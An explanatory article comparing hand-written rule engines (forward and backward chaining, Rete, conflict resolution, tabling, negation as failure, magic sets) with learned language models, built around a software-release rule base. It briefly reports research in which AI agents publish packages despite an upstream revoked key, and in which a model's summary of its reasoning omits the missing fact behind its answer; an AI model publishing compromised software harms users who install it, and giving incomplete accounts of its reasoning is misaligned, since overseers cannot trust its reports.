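# Hand-written rules and inference engines compared with learned models: reliability, observability, and use as a tool

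## Rules, facts and inference engines

A rule-based system is a computer program that stores its knowledge as explicit if-then rules, written by hand, and uses a separate, general-purpose program to apply them to each case. These systems became prominent in the 1970s and 1980s as expert systems, which gave advice in narrow fields such as infectious disease, and companies still run business rules this way. A learned model's behaviour comes instead from numerical parameters fitted to data, and nobody writes down the rules it follows. Large language models, which produce text, are the best-known kind. Some developers now combine the two by letting a language model pass questions to a rule engine. It is an open question whether such an engine serves better as a model's tool or memory than as the whole system.

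In a rule-based system, a fact is a statement about particular things that the system holds as true. For example, revoked(key) records that a certain signing key is no longer valid. A rule is an if-then statement. When its conditions hold, its conclusion follows or the system takes its action. The rule base is the set of rules a system uses, and the inference engine is the general program that applies them to facts. The working memory stores the facts about the current case, both those a user supplied and those the engine has added. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* shows that MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on antibiotics, had this layout, with its static medical knowledge kept separate from the changing patient data.

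Inference engines can chain rules forward or backward. Forward chaining applies rules to known facts to derive new facts, until nothing new follows or the engine reaches a goal. Backward chaining starts from a question and looks for rules and facts that would answer it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives a minimal example in which C follows from the fact A and the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". A forward chainer starts at A and reaches C, while a backward chainer starts with whether C is true and works back to whether A is true. The closure of a set of facts and rules consists of those facts and everything that follows from them under the rules. A conclusion's derivation is the record of the rules and facts that produced it.

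### An example rule base

A small rule base for releasing software makes these terms concrete.

- R1: X is affected if X is revoked.
- R2: X is affected if X depends on Y and Y is affected.
- R3: X may be published if X is reviewed and X is not affected.

The facts are that app depends on lib, lib depends on key, app is reviewed, and key is revoked. In Prolog, a logic programming language whose engine answers questions by backward chaining, the same rules and facts look like this:

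```
affected(X)    :- revoked(X).
affected(X)    :- depends_on(X, Y), affected(Y).
may_publish(X) :- reviewed(X), \+ affected(X).

depends_on(app, lib).
depends_on(lib, key).
reviewed(app).
revoked(key).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and capital letters are variables that can stand for anything. R2 has "affected" in both its conclusion and its conditions, so it can apply to its own results and trace a failure along a chain of any length. R3 contains a "not", written `\+`. The list has no facts stating that anything is unaffected, so the engine treats "app is affected" as false when it cannot prove it. Logicians call this convention negation as failure, and it means that the engine can grant a permission because a fact is missing.

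The situation is a real one for software registries. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, study AI agents that publish packages after a security notice has revoked a key somewhere upstream. The notice names only the key, and the request to publish names only the library at the far end. Their definition of a sound object is the mirror image of R1 and R2. If the object v rests on u₁ to uₙ, then

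pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(uₙ),

where own(v) means that nothing is wrong with v itself and ∧ means "and". Put "affected" for "does not pass" and "revoked" for "something is wrong with v itself", and the formula becomes the pair of rules.

### Why the engine is separate

R1 to R3 deliberately don't specify what the computer should do next. *Knowledge Based Systems* (1985), a set of course slides from the heyday of expert systems, advised, "Don't tell the program what to do, tell it what to know." The engine determines the order of the steps, and it contains nothing about keys or libraries.

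One benefit is that the engine can be reused. MYCIN's developers removed the medical knowledge and kept the rest as EMYCIN, which *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes as a framework that can take a knowledge base for another subject. Another benefit is that people who cannot program can read the rules. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, the physicians who worked on MYCIN easily examined and criticised individual rules and could point to the sources of poor performance.

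Programs can read the rules too, because the engine treats rules as data. In *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, Davis and King describe how MYCIN inspected a rule's conditions before working on them. If one condition was already known to be false, MYCIN could drop the rule and save a long computation. They also show a five-rule grammar that generates strings when the interpreter matches one side of each rule and recognises strings when it matches the other. A system's behaviour therefore depends on its interpreter as well as its rules.

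### Production rules and logic rules

Production rules and logic rules both have an if-then form, and people often confuse them. The conclusion of a production rule is an action, while the conclusion of a logic rule is a statement that follows from other statements. "If a key is revoked, delete every library signed with it" is a production rule. R1 is a logic rule, and so is R3, since it concludes that app may be published but does not publish it.

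The mathematician Emil Post proposed production rules in 1943 as a general mechanism of computation. Allen Newell, who had seen Robert Floyd use them in work on compilers, brought them into artificial intelligence to model human thought. Newell's conversations with Edward Feigenbaum in the 1960s led to their use in DENDRAL, a program for working out the structure of organic molecules, and from there in MYCIN. The if-then form is far older, and *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* mentions Babylonian tablets, catalogued by about 650 BC, that state all their omens and medical prognoses this way. Logic programming, with Prolog as its main language, developed separately from production rules in the 1970s.

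A production system runs in a loop that Davis and King call recognise-act. The interpreter compares the rules with the working memory, selects one that matches, carries out its action, and starts again. In one of their examples, one rule adds the symbols CC and DD to memory whenever XX is present, and another adds BB whenever DD and an expression beginning with EE are both present. Memory has no DD at the start, so only the first rule can act. It adds DD, and the second rule acts on the next cycle. The rules interact only through the memory.

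This makes rules easy to add but the system's overall behaviour harder to predict. Davis and King compare a five-line procedure for adding two digits with a production system for the same task. The procedure gives its running total a starting value once, at the beginning, and a reader can see when this happens. The production system does not follow a list of steps in order, so the corresponding rule needs an odd-looking condition that the starting number is known and no rule has set the running total yet. The production system also stores its results as new rules, and after adding 4 and 2 it has seven rules that no person wrote.

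The meaning of a logic rule does not depend on any engine's loop. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) read the rule `p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X)` as the logical statement that for any x and y, if q(y,x) and s(x) both hold, then p(x,y) holds. Logic determines which statements follow from such rules. The order in which someone typed the rules does not change this, though it can affect whether a particular engine finds those statements. In Datalog, a more restricted rule language without nested terms, only finitely many statements follow from a finite set of facts.

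Kowalski and Sadri (2016), in *Programming in Logic Without Logic Programming*, point out that hardly any systems that use production rules give them a logical meaning, although the rules look as if they had one. Their example is the rule that if you see a wolf, you cry wolf a moment later. If a wolf appears at time 3, a production system cries wolf at time 4. As a sentence of logic, the rule is equally true of someone who also cries wolf at times 1 and 2 for no reason. If the rule applies only outdoors, it is also true of someone who goes inside before the wolf appears and never cries wolf. Many histories make the rule true, but the usual engine can produce only those in which the response comes after the trigger. Kowalski and Sadri built a language in which such rules do have a logical meaning, and proved that its engine is sound (what it does makes the rules true) but incomplete (it misses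 some ways of making them true).

The distinction between logic rules and production rules is not always clear. MYCIN counts as a production system, but its rules mostly drew conclusions, each with a certainty factor between −1 and 1, and its engine mostly chained backward. Still, a guarantee proved for logic rules does not automatically hold for a system whose rules delete records or send invoices.

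### Learned models

A large language model receives text and uses billions of parameters fitted to other text to compute a probability for each possible next piece. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Recent reasoning models write out long intermediate working before they answer. If someone pastes R1 to R3 into such a model and asks whether app may be published, nothing guarantees that the model will apply R2, but it has learned to continue text in ways that usually agree with applying it. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) lists two concerns critics have about this. The network's output is a probability distribution that can put weight on answers that violate a constraint, and people have trouble finding out how the network arrived at a given prediction. Belle and Marcus advocate combining networks with symbolic reasoning, so their list is partly an argument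 for that approach. But the International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, also says that model behaviour is often hard to predict "even for developers".

Belle and Marcus criticize pure logic almost as strongly. In almost every application, nobody has the complete knowledge that a full set of rules would need, few useful statements are true without exception, and images and sound can't be expressed in a manageable number of logical sentences. Learned models replaced hand-written rules where these problems were worst.

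### Three meanings of reliability

A system can be called reliable because it gives the same answer to the same input, because it gives the answer its rules require, or because its answers are true. People who praise rule engines for reliability often mean the first two and let the listener assume the third.

An agent's consistency can be measured separately from its accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run an agent several times on each task and score its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Over ten runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds eight times, and 0 if it succeeds five times. Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that they separate from accuracy. The others are robustness (stable performance when conditions change), predictability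 (confidence that matches results) and safety (limited harm when things go wrong). Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

A deterministic engine with fixed rules and facts always gives the same answer to the same query. Some rule systems are not deterministic. For example, Kowalski and Sadri's language leaves open which of several permitted plans the engine carries out.

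An inference engine can apply its rules correctly and still reach a false conclusion, as the software example shows. If nobody has entered the fact that the key is revoked, the engine will report every time, with a valid derivation, that app may be published. A rule can also be too coarse. R2 counts app as affected even if app uses lib only in its test suite, in which case the revoked key does no harm to anyone who installs app.

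Before an inference engine can run, a person or a model has to translate ordinary language into facts, rules or queries, a step called formalisation. Rabanser and colleagues test whether agents respond alike to "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". An engine receives only the formalised version of either sentence, so its immunity to rewording helps little if the formalisation varies with the wording.

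### Observability and auditability

Observability is how far a person can see the state and the steps that produced an answer. Auditability is an outsider's ability to check a decision afterwards. Systems usually have both, but a system can be observable without being auditable. An engineer may watch every rule fire on a screen, but an inspector cannot check the decision a year later if nobody kept the facts and the version of the rule base used that day. Production systems are prone to this because their engines typically keep only the current state and overwrite earlier ones for efficiency.

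A model whose inner workings nobody understands could still give a derivation from R1 to R3 with its answer, and an outsider could check that derivation line by line without knowing how the model found it. But the outsider cannot treat the model's own account of its reasoning as a derivation. Al-Negheimish and colleagues examined 84 problems on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had correctly answered that a query was unprovable. In 50 of them, the summary of the model's reasoning did not name the missing fact.

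A derivation shows which rule produced a conclusion, but not why anyone should believe the rule. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* makes this point about medical rules, which compress an underlying model of disease that the rule base doesn't contain. An auditor who wants to know whether R2 is a sensible policy has to ask the people who wrote it.

### Four kinds of evidence

Some properties can be proved for every rule base of a given form, for instance that a Datalog program always finishes. Only such proofs give real guarantees, but those guarantees cover what follows from the rules and can't be used to detect a missing fact.

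Accounts of rule-based systems such as MYCIN and XCON, which configured computer orders, cover practical matters that theory leaves out, such as how much work it took to keep the rules up to date and whether anyone used the advice. These accounts don't come from controlled experiments comparing the same hospital or factory with and without the system, and many were written by people who had built the systems.

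Controlled tests measure how often language models answer correctly when given explicit rules. The benchmark by Al-Negheimish and colleagues contains 2,400 generated problems, half of them provable. A Prolog engine confirmed the correct answers, taking half a second on even the largest problem. "Correct" here means only that an answer follows from the rules. The symbols are deliberately meaningless so that a model cannot rely on knowledge of the world. The problems contain no recursion or negation, which excludes rules like R2 and R3.

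Experiments that connect a model to an engine address the practical question most directly. *PrologMCP* (2026) makes Prolog available to language models as a general reasoning tool, and *Euclid-MCP* (2026) does so for business policies and security rules. A score from such a set-up measures the whole chain, so a wrong answer may come from the formalisation, from the rules, or from a model that ignored what the engine returned. Wang and colleagues narrow down the cause for memory by comparing two memories that retrieve records in the same way and show the agent the same fields. Only one of them stores what each verdict rests on and withdraws the verdict when that support fails. A difference in what the agent publishes is therefore hard to attribute to anything other than this feature, at least in the simulated conversations where they took most of their measurements.

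## How forward and backward chaining behave

Forward and backward chaining can draw the same conclusions from a set of logic rules, but they do different amounts of work, and one can run forever on a question that the other answers immediately. Database papers call forward chaining "bottom-up" evaluation and backward chaining "top-down" evaluation. The release rules R1 to R3 illustrate most of this behavior. Their four facts were that app depends on lib, lib depends on key, app is reviewed, and key is revoked.

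### Forward chaining

In the simplest version of forward chaining, the engine works in rounds:

1. Find every way of filling in a rule's variables so that all its conditions are among the current facts.
2. Add the conclusions of those rules to the facts.
3. If this added anything new, start another round. Otherwise, stop.

The engine runs R1 and R2 to the end before R3, because it cannot determine which objects are "not affected" until it has found all the affected ones.

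| Round | What matches | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 with revoked(key) | affected(key) |
| 2 | R2 with depends_on(lib, key) and affected(key) | affected(lib) |
| 3 | R2 with depends_on(app, lib) and affected(lib) | affected(app) |
| 4 | the same three matches again | none |

The engine then checks R3. The facts include reviewed(app), but they also include affected(app), so R3 does not apply and the engine never derives may_publish(app). The closure has seven facts, four given and three derived.

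The closure is a fixed point. Let Γ(I) be the given facts plus every conclusion that one application of the rules to the set I produces. *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (2019) explains that evaluation ends when Γ(I) = I, meaning the rules add nothing more. A rule base can have several fixed points. If two libraries, parser and printer, depend on each other and nobody has revoked either, one fixed point has no affected objects. Another contains both affected(parser) and affected(printer), because R2 derives each from the other. Forward chaining reaches the first, since it adds a fact only when earlier facts support it. Logicians call this the least fixed point because every other fixed point contains it.

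The order in which an engine applies the rules does not change the closure of a positive Datalog program, meaning one without "not". Suppose two engines apply the same rules in different orders until neither can add anything, and engine A ends with some facts that engine B lacks. Consider the first of these facts that A derived. B has all the facts A used to derive it, because this was the first difference. B can therefore still apply the rule, which contradicts the assumption that it had finished. *Making Formulog Fast* (2024) contains a similar proof for two practical methods, one that works in rounds and one that follows up each new fact immediately.

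Forward chaining in Datalog always stops, because the rules can only recombine constants that already occur in the facts and rules. If there are p predicates (relation names such as "affected") with at most a arguments each, and c constants, then at most p × cᵃ facts can exist. The release example has five predicates, at most two arguments and three constants, so the limit is 5 × 3² = 45. The exact number of possible facts is 21, because only depends_on takes two arguments. Every round except the last adds at least one fact, so the number of rounds is limited too. For a fixed set of rules, the limit grows as a power of the number of constants, which can be high if predicates have many arguments.

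Nested terms remove this guarantee. Suppose someone adds the rule that a copy of an affected object is affected, `affected(copy(X)) :- affected(X)`. The engine would derive `affected(copy(key))`, then `affected(copy(copy(key)))`, and so on without end.

### Naive and semi-naive evaluation

The method above is called naive evaluation because it repeats so much work. Take a chain of 100 objects in which each depends on the next and the last is revoked. In round 1, R1 fires and marks object 100 as affected. In round 2, R1 fires again to no effect and R2 marks object 99. Round k has k successful firings, only one of which gives a new fact. Round 100 completes the job, and round 101 repeats all 100 firings just to establish that nothing else follows. The total is

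(1 + 2 + … + 100) + 100 = 5,150 firings

for 100 new facts. For a chain of n objects the total is n(n + 3)/2, so a chain of 1,000 objects takes 501,500 firings.

Semi-naive evaluation only considers matches that use at least one fact from the previous round. The engine keeps those facts in a separate set, usually written Δ (delta), and replaces R2 with a version that looks for affected objects only there:

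affected(X) if depends_on(X, Y) and Δaffected(Y).

On the chain, a rule now fires only once per round. R1 fires once and R2 fires 99 times, for a total of 100 firings. The engine stops when Δ is empty. *Terascale Query Processing in the Browser* (2026) describes the same loop and stopping condition for running Datalog on graphics processors.

Some repetition remains. If app depended on two affected libraries, R2 would derive affected(app) once through each, and the engine would discard the duplicate. Rules with more than one derived predicate among their conditions also need more than one delta version. *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023) gives the example of a rule that joins two paths into a longer one, which needs one version for when the first path is new and another for when the second is new. R2 needs only one version because people, not rules, supply the depends_on facts. Rules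 like the path-joining one are common in programs that analyse other programs, according to *Scaling-Up In-Memory Datalog Processing* (2018).

### The Rete algorithm

These counts leave out the work of finding the matches, which can take much longer than firing the rules. This is a particular problem for production systems, which have to match again after every firing. Forgy (1982), in *Rete*, mentions systems that spent more than nine-tenths of their running time on matching.

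Forgy's Rete algorithm stores partial matches between cycles and processes only the changes. It compiles the conditions of all the rules into a network. Whenever the working memory changes, the engine sends the network a token marked + for an addition or − for a deletion. Some nodes test one element at a time, for example whether it is a depends_on fact. Others join elements from two branches if their shared variables have the same values, and store what has arrived from each branch. At the end of each path, a terminal node signals that a rule has started or stopped matching.

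R2 needs one joining node, which checks that Y has the same value in depends_on(X, Y) and affected(Y). At the start, the node's left memory holds the two depends_on facts and its right memory is empty. When R1 adds affected(key), a + token arrives on the right. The node compares it with the two stored facts, matches it to depends_on(lib, key), and passes the pair to the terminal node, which signals that R2 matches with X = lib. The engine does this without searching the whole working memory.

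For a negated condition, the joining node stores with each element on its left a count of the elements on its right that block it. In R3, reviewed(app) starts with a count of zero and passes through the node, so R3 matches. When affected(app) arrives, the count rises to one and R3 stops matching.

Rules that have tests in common can share parts of the network. In Forgy's example, one rule simplifies expressions of the form 0 + x and another simplifies 0 × x. They share the tests for a simplification goal and for an expression whose first argument is 0, and their paths separate only at the test for the operator.

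Rete's speed depends on the rules and the data. In Forgy's analysis, the number of stored tokens is independent of the working memory's size W in the best case, but grows as W to the power C in the worst, where C is the number of patterns in a rule. With 1,000 elements and three patterns, that could mean on the order of a billion partial matches. The time for one firing grows at a rate between log₂ P and P, where P is the number of rules. Forgy recommends the algorithm only where the data change slowly relative to their total size, because stored matches are of little use if most of the data change on every cycle. Rete has lasted despite these limits. The developers of Drools, an open-source business-rule engine, still list Forgy's article on Apache KIE's *Papers* page, alongside a 1995 thesis on matching for systems with very many rules.

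### Conflict resolution

Forgy calls the set of all current matches the conflict set. The engine must choose one match to fire, which is called conflict resolution. For logic rules the choice affects only speed, but for production rules it can affect the result.

Gordon College's *OPS5 Reference* describes three criteria for choosing which rule to fire in OPS5, a production language that Forgy developed. Refraction prevents the engine from firing the same rule on the same elements twice in a row. Recency favours matches that use newer elements, which the engine identifies by numbers called time tags. If matches are equally recent, specificity favours the rule with more tests. In a worked example, two rules match the same two elements, and the engine fires the one with five tests instead of the one with four. UT Austin's *Conflict Resolution* notes that recency gives the search a depth-first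 bias, because the engine keeps working from the elements it has just added.

CLIPS, a rule engine that NASA began developing in 1985, lets programmers give each rule a priority, called its salience. CLIPS's *Defrule Construct* lists seven strategies for ordering matches of equal salience. The default, depth, puts newer matches ahead of older ones. Some ties remain, and the engine breaks them arbitrarily, in a way that depends on the implementation.

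The release rules show that the order in which facts enter memory can determine whether the system wrongly grants a permission, even when the rules and facts are the same. Suppose someone writes R1 to R3 as CLIPS rules that add their conclusions to memory, all with equal salience. If reviewed(app) enters memory before revoked(key), the match for R1 is newer and goes on top of the list. R1 fires, R2 fires twice, and affected(app) then removes R3 from the list before it can fire. But if revoked(key) enters first, R3 is on top. It fires and adds may_publish(app) because memory doesn't yet contain any affected objects. R1 and R2 then derive affected(app), but may_publish(app) remains in memory.

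A programmer can fix this by giving R3 a lower salience, so that it fires only when R1 and R2 have no matches left. The CLIPS manual recommends salience for such cases and warns against relying on the strategy, because a later reader of the code can't tell what order the programmer intended. It adds that dozens of salience values can be just as confusing, and that a well-designed program rarely needs more than five to ten. For testing, CLIPS offers a strategy that orders matches at random, which can reveal whether a program's results depend on the order.

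Actions that delete facts cause a related problem. In an example from the same manual, one rule adds b if a is present, and another deletes a and adds c if a and d are both present. Memory starts with a and d. If the rule that adds b fires first, memory ends up with b, c and d. If the deleting rule fires first, memory ends up with only c and d, because the other rule needs a. The argument that order doesn't matter depends on conditions staying true once they become true, and deleting a fact can make a condition false again.

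Deletion also allows a production system to run forever on a fixed set of objects. Suppose one rule withdraws any published library that is affected, and another publishes any reviewed library that is withdrawn. A library that is both reviewed and affected will alternate between published and withdrawn forever. Refraction only blocks repeated firing on unchanged elements, although Gordon College credits it with preventing infinite loops. In OPS5, modifying an element gives it a new time tag, so after either rule fires, the library counts as new data for the other. No general test can detect every such loop, because production rules can express any computation, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every other program whether it will halt.

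### Backward chaining

A backward chainer keeps a list of goals to prove, which at first holds only the question. It takes the leftmost goal and looks for a fact or a rule conclusion that unifies with it. Two expressions unify if some choice of values for their variables makes them identical. For example, affected(app) unifies with affected(X) when X = app, but revoked(app) does not unify with revoked(key). If the goal unifies with a rule's conclusion, the engine replaces the goal with the rule's conditions. If the goal unifies with a fact, the engine removes it. When the list is empty, the engine has a proof.

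This procedure is called SLD resolution. Suppose the goals are A₁, …, Aₙ, a rule has the conclusion B and the conditions B₁, …, Bₘ, and the substitution θ makes A₁ and B identical. The new list of goals is then

(B₁, …, Bₘ, A₂, …, Aₙ)θ,

where θ replaces the variables throughout.

Several rules often match the same goal. Prolog tries them in the order they appear in the program, following each as far as it can before trying the next (depth-first search). When a goal fails, Prolog backtracks to the most recent point where it had another option, clears the variable values it has set since then, and tries that option.

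For the question whether app may be published, the search looks like this:

```
may_publish(app)
  reviewed(app)                     a fact
  \+ affected(app)                  try to prove affected(app)
    R1: revoked(app)                no such fact, so backtrack
    R2: depends_on(app, Y)          Y = lib
        affected(lib)
          R1: revoked(lib)          no such fact, so backtrack
          R2: depends_on(lib, Z)    Z = key
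              affected(key)
                R1: revoked(key)    a fact
```

The search for affected(app) succeeds, so the negated condition fails. No other rule concludes may_publish(app), so Prolog answers "false". Forward chaining went through the same facts in the opposite order, starting with revoked(key) and reaching app last.

A question can contain variables. Given affected(W), Prolog returns W = key, W = app and W = lib in turn, backtracking to find each further answer. The answers come in this order because R1 comes before R2 and the fact about app comes before the fact about lib. Rearranging the program changes only the order of the answers.

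The handbook chapter *Logic Programming* (1990) traces logic programming to a 1974 article by Robert Kowalski. Apt and van Emden, in *Contributions to the Theory of Logic Programming*, connected backward chaining to fixed points. For rules without "not", SLD resolution has a successful proof of a statement exactly when the statement belongs to the least fixed point, so forward and backward chaining support the same conclusions. But Prolog's depth-first search can fail to find a proof even when one exists.

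### Endless loops and tabling

Prolog runs into trouble with parser and printer, the two unrevoked libraries that depend on each other. To prove affected(parser), it first tries R1, which fails because parser has not been revoked. It then tries R2, which requires proving affected(printer) because parser depends on printer. R1 fails there too, and R2 leads back to affected(parser). Prolog does not check whether it has already tried this goal, so it repeats the loop until it runs out of memory or someone stops it. Forward chaining finds no match for R1 or R2 in its first round and stops.

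The order of the rules can decide whether such a loop occurs. Suppose someone revokes parser. With R1 first, Prolog immediately finds revoked(parser) and answers yes, though it still enters the loop if asked for further proofs. With R2 first, it loops forever and never reaches R1, even though R1 gives a one-step proof. Language models that write Prolog programs can produce circular rules like these, and the engine doesn't warn about them before running them.

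Tabling fixes the problem by recording each goal and the answers found for it. When a goal comes up again, the engine uses the answers already in the table, and any that other branches add later, instead of expanding the goal again. In the example, the engine opens a table for affected(parser) and then one for affected(printer). When affected(parser) comes up again, the engine finds its table, which has no answers yet. No other branches are left, so neither table can gain an answer. The engine marks both as complete and empty, and affected(parser) fails.

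In Datalog, only finitely many different goals can arise, so backward chaining with tabling stops as reliably as forward chaining. Programmers can turn tabling on for individual predicates. In SWI-Prolog, a widely used version of Prolog, the line `:- table affected/1.` is enough for the release rules. The tables take up extra memory. With nested terms, the number of different goals can be infinite, and tabling no longer guarantees that backward chaining will stop.

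### Negation as failure

Negation as failure is a procedure that treats a statement as false when the search for a proof ends without finding one. The closed-world assumption is the corresponding claim about the data, that every statement that does not follow from the facts and rules is false. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the source of the facts. It can be reasonable for a registry that records every revocation, but not for a medical record that lists no allergies if nobody asked the patient.

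Prolog's search may not reach the answer that the closed-world assumption gives. Under that assumption, affected(parser) is false when nobody has revoked parser or printer. Prolog without tabling never reaches that answer, because its search goes on forever, and a search has to end before it can count as a failure. If parser is reviewed, the query may_publish(parser) therefore gets no answer. Apt and van Emden characterised finite failure, where the search ends, separately from success. The distinction matters here because affected(parser) is absent from the least fixed point but present in a larger one, where parser and printer support each other.

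Negation also makes the order of conditions matter, although in logic the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference. Suppose a library named tool is reviewed and has no dependencies. R3 checks first whether X is reviewed, so the query may_publish(W) returns W = tool. If someone swaps the two conditions, Prolog reaches `\+ affected(W)` before W has a value. It then searches for any affected object and finds key, so the negated condition fails and the query returns no library that may be published. A direct query about tool would still return the right answer, so tests that only ask about particular libraries would not reveal the mistake.

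Forward chaining also has difficulty with negation, which is why R3 had to wait. In round 1 the engine has not yet derived affected(app), so R3 would wrongly grant permission. The standard solution divides the program into layers called strata. A predicate must be in a higher stratum than any predicate it negates, and at least as high as any predicate it uses without negation. Here "affected" belongs to the lower stratum and "may_publish" to the upper one. As *Scaling-Up In-Memory Datalog Processing* explains, the engine evaluates the strata from lowest to highest and treats the results of the lower ones as given. Within each stratum the negated facts no longer change, so the order of the rules again makes no difference. The proof in *Making Formulog Fast* covers stratified programs as well as positive ones. A CLIPS programmer might enforce the same order by hand by giving R3 a low salience,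 but without a check that the layers are correct.

Some programs have no such division, because a predicate depends on its own negation. Consider these two rules:

- Ship X if X is reviewed and X is not on hold.
- Put X on hold if X is reviewed and X is not for shipping.

If app is reviewed, the rules allow either shipping it or holding it, and give no reason to prefer one over the other. Prolog goes back and forth between the two rules forever. Logicians have proposed several ways to interpret such programs. Some accept both outcomes as alternative solutions, while others leave both undecided. Fitting, in *Fixpoint Semantics for Logic Programming*, says that the behaviour of negation is one reason the field has such a great variety of theories.

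Fitting is referring to non-monotonicity. When rules use negation, a new fact can remove a conclusion, whereas without negation it can only add conclusions. For example, the release rules allow app to be published only until someone records revoked(key). The answers before and after are both correct for the facts available at the time. A backward chainer gives the new answer the next time someone asks. A forward chainer that has stored may_publish(app) has to delete it, either by starting over or by using an incremental form of Datalog that updates only the conclusions the change affects.

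### Which direction is cheaper

Forward chaining is useful when people ask many questions about the same facts, or when a new fact should trigger something without anyone asking. On the chain of 100 objects, semi-naive evaluation takes 100 firings to find every affected object, and it can then answer any question by looking up a fact. Prolog needs 100 goals of the form affected(X) to establish that object 1 is affected, 99 for object 2, and so on. Asking about every object takes 5,050 goals in total.

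Backward chaining takes less computation when someone has one question and most of the data are irrelevant to it. A registry may hold a million packages, but the search for may_publish(app) visits only app and the objects it depends on. A forward chainer would first work out every affected package in the registry. A backward chainer can also find relevant rules more easily. Amzi's *Performance*, a chapter on speeding up inference engines, notes that a backward chainer looks up rules by their conclusion, whereas a forward chainer needs an index for the more complex patterns in the rules' conditions.

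But plain backward chaining can repeat far more work than naive forward chaining did on the chain. Suppose app sits above 20 layers of two libraries each, making 41 objects in total. It depends on both libraries in the first layer, and each library depends on both libraries in the next layer. If none of the objects is revoked, Prolog must follow every path before affected(app) fails. The number of goals doubles with each layer, for a total of 2²¹ − 1, or 2,097,151. Tabling reduces that total to 41.

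### Magic sets

Magic sets make a forward chainer concentrate on a particular question. *Optimization of Bound Disjunctive Queries with Constraints* credits the technique to François Bancilhon and colleagues in 1986. It leaves the engine alone and rewrites the program, adding rules that work out which objects matter to the question. For the question whether app is affected, R1 and R2 become:

```
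relevant(app).
relevant(Y) :- relevant(X), depends_on(X, Y).
affected(X) :- relevant(X), revoked(X).
affected(X) :- relevant(X), depends_on(X, Y), affected(Y).
```

The first line comes from the question. The second makes everything that a relevant object depends on relevant too. The last two are R1 and R2 with an extra condition that restricts them to relevant objects. An ordinary forward chainer will now derive relevant(lib) and relevant(key), and then affected(key), affected(lib) and affected(app). It derives nothing about packages that app does not use.

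Researchers usually write "magic" where this program has "relevant". *Goal-Driven Reasoning in DatalogMTL with Magic Sets* (2024) applies the method to a rule of the same form as R2, with a question about a person named Arthur instead of app. *Magic Sets for Disjunctive Datalog Programs* (2012) explains that the engine derives a magic fact whenever backward chaining, a top-down search, would have pursued the corresponding goal. The forward chainer visits the same objects as Prolog would, but it stores each one only once, so circular dependencies do not make it loop forever.

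On the chain of 100 objects, a question about object 99 now takes three firings instead of 100. One marks object 100 as relevant, and two mark objects 100 and 99 as affected. A question about object 1 takes 199 firings, because every object is relevant and the engine has to mark the other 99 as relevant before it does the original 100 firings. The rewriting can also complicate a simple program by introducing recursive definitions, as *Enhancing magic sets with an application to ontological reasoning* (2019) shows.

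Negation is harder to combine with magic sets. *Extended Magic for Negation* (2019) notes that top-down evaluation handles stratified negation unchanged, while researchers struggled to find an equally good method for forward chaining directed by a question. Suppose a rule says that X may replace Y if X is reviewed, X is not affected, X is listed as a substitute for Y, and Y is affected. If the engine checks these conditions in order, it needs to check whether Y is affected only when X is not. The straightforward rewriting therefore makes Y relevant on the condition that X is not affected. But "affected" now depends on "relevant", so "relevant" depends on its own negation, and the rewritten program is no longer stratified. One fix is to drop the negated condition from the rule for relevance. The engine then sometimes checks a Y it could have skipped, but its answers stay correct. *Extended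 Magic for Negation* gives a more refined transformation with precise limits on its running time for stratified programs, and leaves unstratified programs to future work.

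## What can be audited, and what is guaranteed

Forward and backward chaining have the same guarantee. An inference step is sound if it cannot lead from true conditions to a false conclusion. If every step is sound and the engine has no bugs, every conclusion follows from the facts and rules, meaning that it is true in any situation where they are all true.

The proof is an induction on the height of the derivation, which is the number of rule applications along its longest branch:

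1. At height 0, the conclusion is one of the given facts, so it is true whenever the facts are.
2. Suppose the claim holds for derivations up to height n. A derivation of height n + 1 ends by applying a rule "if B₁, …, Bₘ, then A" to conditions that have derivations of height n or less. Those conditions are true whenever the facts and rules are. Since the rule is true too, so is A.

This covers R1 and R2, where an engine that misses some conclusions is unhelpful but not unsafe. It does not cover R3, which relies on negation as failure, so its condition that X is not affected has no derivation of its own. If the engine misses a derivation of affected(app), R3 will grant a permission that the rules forbid. For rules with negation, the guarantee therefore also requires the engine to find every conclusion in the lower stratum.

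The proof doesn't extend to MYCIN's certainty factors either, because a conclusion with a factor of 0.8 is neither plainly true nor plainly false.

### False facts, wrong rules and faulty engines

The guarantee holds only if the facts and rules are true, which the engine cannot check. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) describes a program that enforced a bad rule perfectly. The program, MATRIX, records which policies and facts an AI agent's decisions rest on. One of its rules blocks a decision if the case file lacks a required type of authority. On the first synthetic files produced outside the setting in which Salas had written the rule, it blocked every incomplete file but also every complete one. The tests were small, but the fault was clearly in the rule. Salas also points out that if a model accepts the wrong policy as applicable, MATRIX will faithfully record that wrong judgment.

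Engine bugs are easier to guard against. If the engine outputs a derivation, a second program can check it by looking up each rule, filling in the variables and comparing the result. Checking a derivation is much simpler than searching for one, so an auditor can trust a positive conclusion without trusting the engine that found it.

### Auditing the derivation of affected(app)

The derivation from the release rules has three rule applications and rests on three given facts:

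```
affected(app)                    R2 with X = app, Y = lib
├─ depends_on(app, lib)          given
└─ affected(lib)                 R2 with X = lib, Y = key
   ├─ depends_on(lib, key)       given
   └─ affected(key)              R1 with X = key
      └─ revoked(key)            given
```

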